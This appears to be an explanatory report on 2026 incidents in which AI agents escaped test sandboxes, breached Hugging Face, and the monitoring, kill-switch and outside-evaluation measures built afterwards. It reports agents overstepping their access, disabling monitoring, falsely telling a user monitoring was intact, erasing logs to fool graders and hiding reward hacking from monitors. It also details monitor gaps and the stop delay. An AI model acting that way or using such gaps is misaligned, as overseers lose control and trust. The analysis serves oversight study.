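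Agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions. Most had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checks how an agent got the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission |
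| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the agents, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent |
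| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

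Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and stopped taking part. Another wrote that it should not harm systems outside its task, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anyone reading this reasoning in real time would have had good reason to stop the test.

Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into or interfered with US government websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. In one case agents gained access to a Medicare portal, and the access came to light only weeks later. Anthropic also disclosed, at the end of July, that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

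### Warnings before the breach

Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the tests, but OpenAI's ordinary security tools were running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

The alert of 27 June came closest to preventing the attack. A security tool detected unusual activity on the research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the same service, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not understand why the message board mattered, although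 another team had seen it in May.

A better detector might therefore have changed little. In June OpenAI had an accurate alert, a largely correct explanation and staff with the authority to respond, but it let the test continue. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, software also flagged the attacker's account, and OpenAI decided against calling the police.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials from its own investigation.

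In June, the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed how it handles the most severe alerts. Staff who receive one now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Some false alarms will therefore interrupt expensive research, especially when the evidence takes more than half an hour to examine.

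OpenAI also stopped using the model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company says this delayed its research at significant cost.

### The rebuilt monitoring system

OpenAI described its new monitoring system on 29 October. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model can use tools, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). It also covers all internal use of Codex. The system now covers hacking tests like those in July.

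The system starts with activation probes, low-compute classifiers that Anthropic and Google also use on customer traffic. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. It also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, partly because it is still testing whether the probes can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

How much the random sample helps depends on whether the system samples individual steps or whole conversations. Suppose the probes miss an agent's misbehaviour completely. If the system samples each step independently, a single bad step has a 5% chance of further review. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad step is about 50% if the agent takes 14 of them, and about 90% if it takes 45. But if the system samples whole conversations, an agent that does everything in one conversation has a 5% chance of review, however many bad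 steps it takes.

OpenAI sends its most sensitive activity, from internal Codex use and from reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, straight to an AI reviewer without screening it with probes first, NDTV Profit reports. The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. For this work, it checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because an agent can do a lot of damage in a single long turn.

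If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's full history, look up what the test was supposed to measure, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. This context helps prevent false alarms, since a hacking test may require the monitored agent to try to break into a computer. OpenAI uses one investigator for security problems that may need immediate action and another for behaviour that researchers should study.

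For sensitive work, a further stage compares the agent's conversation with network logs, other system records and information from earlier incidents. This helps because an agent's account of its work can be false. In July, some agents tried to erase or alter records of what they had done in order to deceive the test's grader. A network log can show a connection to an outside company that the agent never mentions.

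People become involved at the last stage of monitoring. When the alert system is on, high-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes of the first alert. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically while staff investigate.

The arrangement saves computing by running the lighter checks first and the heavier ones only on what the lighter ones flag. Even so, monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers. Anthropic's classifiers added close to that much before the company put a probe in front of them. OpenAI saves less on its most sensitive work, because it doesn't run the probes there.

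OpenAI has adapted the system for some customers who use its most capable models, but this version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the product allows, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Businesses can also send the alerts to their own security teams. Leaving the review to customers protects their privacy, but a user who is in a hurry or doesn't understand the warning may let the agent continue.

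### Control Room

A monitor can detect an attack without being able to stop it. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for cutting off agents and other research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works.

When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. The job sends this number with each request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop the job by telling Control Room to cancel the authorisation. The model then produces no more output for that job.

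A cancelled job can continue for up to 35 seconds, until its stored permission runs out. The software stores recent permissions because it handles a huge number of requests and would otherwise have to check each one with Control Room. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because there are only a few such systems and they work similarly. Research jobs, by contrast, run on many different programs that change often. If each program needed its own off switch, a mistake in one could leave OpenAI unable to stop an agent.

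If Control Room fails, the models stop answering requests until it is working again, so an agent that disabled it would cut itself off. The drawback is that an ordinary technical fault in Control Room can also interrupt all the research that depends on it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that when OpenAI announced the system, the automatic stop already applied to research on its most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also searches continually for models running outside the system.

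The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an instruction to stop. In July, the attack on Hugging Face began eight days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to act, so a faster shutdown alone would not have affected the break-in.

Cutting off a model also leaves other software running, and the access its agents have gained can outlast them. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may continue, although it can get no more output from the model. In July the agents created 22 administrator accounts inside OpenAI's systems, which staff had to remove separately. Agents using a different model also found keys left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

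CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent measurements of Control Room's performance. The company also has not said how often it has used the system to stop a job, or how many of those stops were mistakes.

### The July replay

OpenAI tested the new monitors on a recording of what the agents did in July. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time for someone to stop the test.

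But the replay is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch a new attack, because the company had used its investigation to make the monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. The replay shows that the monitors would catch the same attack if it were repeated, but a new attack may use different methods.

The replay also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would have detected the July attack even sooner, but staff would have learned to ignore it. To find out whether the alert would be useful, OpenAI would need to run the monitors on a large amount of ordinary work and count how often they went off.

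Also, no one had to act on the alert. In June, staff had looked into a real warning about the same test and let the test continue. The new 30-minute rule should make that less likely, but a recording can't show whether people would follow the rule at night or when stopping would disrupt an important experiment.

It is also unclear which escape the 30-hour figure is measured from. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet on 8 July, three days before the breach, so an alert half an hour later would have preceded the breach by more than two days. The figure may therefore be measured from a later escape, such as the one OpenAI describes on the night of 9 July. If so, some agents had already been online for about a day when the alert in the replay went off.

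OpenAI did the reconstruction itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A stronger test would mix attacks that the monitors' designers had not seen with ordinary work, and count the missed attacks and false alarms.

### The live escape of 20 September

In September, during a training run, OpenAI gave a model the task of identifying the author of a blog post from clues. The model was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool didn't find the answer, it discovered a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a chatbot outside the company. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the model first asked for the capital of France and then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen were about the task, and the others were about ways to search or reach the web. The model never identified the author, and told the user so.

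The first outside answer arrived at 09:50. The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a staff member acknowledged it at 10:05. The model kept running until about 12:34.

| | Replay of the July attack | Escape on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the system monitored | A recording of a known attack | A training run in progress |
| First alert | About 30 minutes after an escape | 12 minutes after the first outside answer |
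| Human response | None needed | Staff acknowledged the alert 3 minutes later |
| Time until the run stopped | Not tested | More than 2½ hours after the first outside answer |

The September case is better evidence about detection because the monitors were checking a live run and had no recording of this escape to learn from. They identified the problem within minutes, whereas in July the alert that made OpenAI stop the tests came only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the model already had outside access when the September alert came. A more dangerous model, or one with a wider connection, might have done serious damage in those 12 minutes.

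OpenAI was much slower to stop the model than to detect the escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room. If it had been working during the escape, a person who ordered a stop at 10:05 could have ended the model's output by 10:06.

The incident also contradicted part of OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training run was safe enough. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI's later review found earlier attempts to gain network access, some of which its security systems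 had not properly detected. OpenAI can only report alert times for escapes it noticed at the time, so the 12-minute figure may make the system look faster than it usually is.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes this as the second such pause, after the improvements that followed the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had escaped.

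OpenAI also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the escape, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توقف تدريب أقوى نماذجها بعد اختراقه لحدوده*. By November its policy was to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and to have teams of its strongest models try to break out so that staff could find weaknesses first. This reduces the need for a fast alert, but it also stops models from practising on the live web during training, even though customers will expect them to use it.

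### When the reasoning reveals less

Much of the monitoring depends on what a model writes about its reasoning. OpenAI says the agents' written reasoning in July was highly explicit, even when they were trying to deceive the test's grader. If a model planned the same attack without writing down its intentions, the monitor would have to judge it by its actions, and in a hacking test many of those look like the assigned work.

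Newer models may be harder to monitor. According to thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety report says GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. It also shows more signs of evaluation awareness, which means recognising that it is being tested. Thezvi says GPT-6 Astra already did this often, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning. He expects this kind of monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, but accepts that for now a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions could catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

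The July replay is less reassuring if a model can evade a monitor in a test, even though it may not do so in ordinary use, because the monitors in the replay succeeded on agents that described their plans openly. To find out how much the system depends on that openness, OpenAI would need to repeat the replay with reasoning that reveals less.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. A model can even behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how their evaluators would judge them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, though not for predicting exactly how often each would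 misbehave.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. Suppose a model has to write a program, but finds a file containing the solution and copies it. In its reasoning, it writes that copying is easier than solving the problem. If the grader reads this and lowers the reward, the model may learn to stop copying, or it may learn to copy without mentioning it. OpenAI says it has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in the reward while hiding this in their reasoning.

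For this reason, OpenAI keeps the reasoning away from the graders that set the reward during training. A separate monitor reads the reasoning instead. When it flags an attempt, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data, so the model gets no direct reward for hiding its intentions from the monitor. Because the monitor runs separately, training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish.

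The disadvantage is that a model can receive a reward for misconduct the monitor has already detected. This is a serious problem because OpenAI believes that rewarding cheating in training may have contributed to the July attack. In one training task, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward.

OpenAI can reduce this problem by repairing the faulty task or having graders penalise the action itself. It says the existing reward did penalise the model's behaviour in the September escape. Penalising actions is safer for monitoring than penalising reasoning, but a grader can do it only if the action is visible and clearly wrong.

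Some pressure to hide misconduct remains even if no grader reads the reasoning. OpenAI uses the monitors' findings to help decide whether to continue or change a training run. If it repeatedly abandons models whose reasoning reveals misconduct and keeps those whose reasoning doesn't, it may select for models that reveal less. The company could avoid this completely only by ignoring what its monitors find.

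### Agents that disable the monitors

Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring twice in October during ordinary coding work. On 3 October an employee asked a GPT-6.1 Sol agent to create test tasks from staff feedback and told it not to send any messages about the work. The agent treated this instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitoring while moving a program to a new system, then falsely told the user that it had not disabled the monitoring.

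In the first case, the agent may have badly misread an instruction. The false statement in the second case is more worrying, because a user who relied on the agent's report would have believed the monitor was still running. Neither incident led to a break-in at another organisation. OpenAI is making it harder for agents to disable monitoring, and is studying whether they tend to evade it.

A monitor is safer if the agent it watches can't change the software the monitor runs on. Control Room follows this principle by placing its check outside the research program. Separation is difficult with coding agents because companies use them to change software, which may include parts of the monitoring system. Companies could require a person to approve any change to that system, but this would slow the work and would fail if the person accepted the agent's description without checking it.

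Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, examined OpenAI's internal systems between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get past security limits and act with all of the user's permissions. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

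## Safety spending and outside checks after the failures of 2026

OpenAI used computing power and staff time to rebuild its monitoring, and lost progress on its models during the pauses. Since the summer, other companies and governments have also promised money and people for AI safety. These promises are hard to compare because some are in dollars and others in staff or computers, and "safety" can cover anything from research on a model's goals to the locks on a data centre.

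### Computing power, staff and publications

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The pledge was for alignment research and did not cover filters on customers' requests. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it close to 20%.

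The promise would also have become easier to keep every year, because it applied only to the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's capacity has grown tenfold since then, the promised 20% would now be 2% of the total. This 20% is separate from the 20% that monitoring now adds to the computing it covers, which is the extra computing needed to run a safeguard.

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are rough. Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writes that they "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a lower estimate from the documentary *The AI Doc*, that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) and fewer than 200 work on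 its safety.

Anthropic alone moved about 150 product engineers to safety and security work in 2026. If the film's figure included such people, this move would have increased the world's safety staff by at least three quarters. The film's figure probably covers only specialist researchers. People who train classifiers, investigate hackers' accounts or protect model weights from theft might appear in one count but not another. Product engineers also need time to learn the work, so transferring 150 of them adds less at first than hiring 150 experienced safety staff would.

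Another way to judge a laboratory's priorities is to count what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers that Google DeepMind has listed since 2023. The author had a Gemini model read each title and estimate the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Items with at least a 50% probability of being about safety counted as safety research. The author then fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share of its publications had changed.

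Anthropic's share fell clearly over the years, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. This surprised the author, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But a company's share can fall without any cut in its safety research. If Anthropic published 10 safety posts and 10 others one year, then 12 and 28 the next, its share would drop from 50% to 30% even though it published more about safety. The author suspects something like this happened, since Anthropic now has many more products to announce.

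The comparison between companies is even weaker. A blog post on a company's front page differs from a paper in an index, and 59 posts over ten years is only about six a year. The method also counts a short announcement the same as two years of research. The counts can't measure what a laboratory spends, though they may indicate what it wants to talk about.

### What one billion dollars counts

The largest sum promised after the failures came from Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years "in building capacity in this area", meaning independent evaluation of advanced AI. Accenture described the same money more broadly, as investment "in AI safety", which could include work unrelated to checking Anthropic.

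The two sums of one billion each may also overlap. Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation work, so Accenture might pay evaluators with money that Anthropic has already counted toward its own billion.

Anthropic's commitment averages $200 million a year. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

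$200 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.3%

At that rate, Anthropic takes in revenue equal to its yearly commitment in a little over a day. Nobody has published an audit of the revenue figure, and sales may rise or fall a lot in five years. The calculation shows that Anthropic could easily afford more outside evaluation. It doesn't measure the share of revenue Anthropic spends on safety, because the $1 billion is a minimum and excludes salaries and computing for the company's own safety teams. Accenture, which had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, is committing a similar share of its revenue.

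If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only an assumption, together they would cost $75 million a year. That is well under half of the yearly commitment to evaluation, but moving them may have mattered more to Anthropic because it took them away from products.

### Why nobody can tell how the money is divided

No AI company has published accounts that separate spending on monitoring and filtering from spending on alignment research. Separating them is hard partly because the same work often serves both. Researchers developed activation probes while studying how models work inside, and companies now use them as filters. OpenAI's monitors catch agents that misbehave, and its researchers can use the same alerts to see which training tasks reward cheating. Companies would need a rule for dividing such costs, and two companies could choose different rules.

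If a company checks every request, its monitoring costs rise as customers send more requests, while its research spending rises only when managers decide to raise it. Monitoring could therefore take up a growing share of the safety budget just because a product became popular.

Published spending figures don't show whether companies spend too much on guarding models and too little on making them trustworthy, as some critics think. OpenAI's broken compute pledge is evidence of how it treated one alignment team in 2023 and 2024, but not of how it divides its money now. Companies could help by reporting how much they spend each year on each of alignment research, monitoring and filtering, security, and outside evaluation, with computing listed separately from pay. Readers would still need evidence of how much harm each kind of work prevented.

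### Public money

Governments spend much less on testing models than the companies spend on building them. The UK's AI Security Institute has put its budget at about £66 million a year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. That would add £40 million a year, or about 60%, if spread over three years, and would nearly triple the budget if spent in one.

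Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year. That is a twentieth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on evaluation each year, yet CAISI has had to test both the safeguards on Fable 5 and the abilities of the strongest Chinese models. It can't match Anthropic's salaries on that budget, and one long investigation could use up a large part of it.

The institute's £120 million is part of a larger British package. The table also includes a unit to investigate rogue agents, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists as a Budget measure.

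| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems and developing technical standards |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents in which agents go rogue |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |
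| Vulnerability centre (NERV) | £70 million | Finding weak points in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |

The last three rows total £295 million, compared with £160 million for examining AI systems and their failures, so most of this new British money goes to protecting people and computers from attacks, whichever model the attacker uses. Unlike the companies, the government has published figures that allow this comparison, though only for the new money.

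The biosecurity initiative includes a £100 million laboratory, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits cost the companies less than their face value because the companies are providing their own product. The credits also make a public laboratory partly dependent on two of the companies whose models may create the risks it studies.

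### Evaluators inside the companies

Most evidence that safeguards work comes from the companies that built them. OpenAI ran the replay of the July attack, Anthropic measured its own classifiers, and outside testers have usually had access to a finished model for a limited time. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise that day and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

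Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. They could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, look for problems it has overlooked and report incidents to the public. An evaluator who only tests the finished model can't do most of this. For example, tests of OpenAI's released models would not have revealed that staff received an accurate alert in June 2026 but let the hacking test continue.

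Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is in charge of the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement is non-exclusive and that Anthropic planned to announce more evaluators. Anthropic will need them if it wants the arrangement to look independent. It had already formed a business group with Accenture, and the two planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). An unfavourable report on Claude could damage a product that Accenture sells to its clients.

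On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its payment should not depend on what it finds. Accenture's business group with Anthropic seems to break the condition on other business. Anthropic says pooled or government money should eventually pay for such work, but that it is funding Accenture itself because the need is urgent.

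METR, which investigated the July attack, has been discussing a similar role at Anthropic that METR would fund itself. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is small, so it is hard to find people who understand the models and have no such ties.

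A company can still influence what the public reads about an assessment it didn't pay for. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment covered how much the model could speed up AI research but not the model's alignment, so a reader who learned only that METR had "assessed" Opus 5.5 could easily think its alignment had been assessed too.

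### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study how AI models behave or how they work inside.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
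| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later, under a preliminary agreement, the company's monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

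One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. The July replay did not settle this question, because the agents in July had described their plans so openly.

The programme mostly leaves out safeguards against misuse by customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. That is a sensible place to begin after the summer's attacks, but it means the assessors won't, for now, tell the public how many dangerous requests get past ChatGPT's filters, whether OpenAI's reviewers make good decisions about calling the police, or how often Daybreak approves the wrong person.

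### How much the assessors can see

Many researchers said that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she says, referring to the staff messaging service.

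Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This could discourage employees from raising concerns about their managers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

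Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees. He may hold a grudge, but he knows better than most what the earlier investigators needed.

Transluce, which agreed to take part, supports the critics' main factual claim. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

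OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The company has legitimate reasons to limit access, since its source code and weights are valuable and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Those reasons are stronger for the weights than for conversations with staff. Assessors can't learn why staff let the hacking test continue in June from a record of the agents' behaviour. They might learn it from messages between staff and interviews with them, but this is the evidence they will find hardest to get.

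Even generous access is of limited use without enough time. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the July attack spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Six people from Apollo Research working for four months should be able to read far more of the evidence themselves.

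### What the assessors can publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes a further restriction that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a colleague had ignored an alert, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed the damaging account or Apollo found a record of the alert and what followed.

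If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights. It will publish a list of its requests, showing which ones OpenAI approved or declined, and it can say whether redactions affected its findings. Readers will then at least know where the gaps are, which they can't learn from a company's own safety report.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in a model like the one behind most of the July attack, it would have to leave that problem out of its public report. It would send the complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them. Customers, other laboratories and people whose systems were at risk would depend on the committee to warn them.

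Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but insists that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. The four organisations may well find problems that OpenAI missed, but a clean report would be weak evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI decided in advance much of what the assessors could look at.

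### The White House accord and company frameworks

The November programme could also help OpenAI keep an earlier promise. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying the new assessments support its commitments under the accord. If narrow access is enough to satisfy the accord, other signatories have little reason to offer more.

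Auditors also need a standard to check against. Most large developers have written frameworks for handling catastrophic risks, but these contain few measurable standards. All twelve companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a threshold for danger, such as how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, with a threshold for how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that level of danger. For example, a company could promise not to release such a model if testers found a universal jailbreak within 2,000 hours, or if an outside institute made progress towards one. Under this rule, outsiders could have said that Fable 5 failed, because the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards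 one.

Companies also often keep their options open by saying that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and by promising to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Several judge risk relative to what competitors have released, so they could all lower their standards together. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

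Some of these weaknesses are avoidable. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, but a company that adopted the group's best practice on each point would have scored 54%. Developers have revised some of the frameworks since the review, so individual scores may be out of date. A precise number can be a bad one if a company chooses it because it is easy to meet, or if the science can't yet connect it to real harm.

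### Checks with legal force

Laws increasingly rely on these frameworks. California requires large developers to publish one that covers internal use of their models as well as public releases, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. Anthropic brings in $65 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes. It is also unclear what counts as a violation, and vague rules are harder to break than precise ones, so a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

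ITPro reports that California also sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The claims have not gone to trial. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to release internal messages, which the company's invited assessors can't demand.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the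 EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Commission can demand more detail than companies have chosen to publish, but it needs enough technical staff to judge what it receives.

Illinois will require audits of advanced AI developers from 2028. By then companies will have replaced the models they sell today several times, and some of today's tests will probably be too easy. The usefulness of the audits will depend on what auditors have to check. If a company commits in its framework only to keeping risks "acceptable", an auditor can confirm that the right people met and approved a filter, but can't judge whether the filter was good enough.

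## The dispute over direction: guard the model, change the model or protect its targets

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises about safeguards, but people who work on AI safety disagree about whether safeguards deserve most of the effort. OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding layers of safeguards. Some critics would leave dangerous skills out of the models, and others would strengthen the computers and institutions that attackers target. In September 2026, some of the companies' leaders and researchers said that AI development should slow down.

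### The case for more layers

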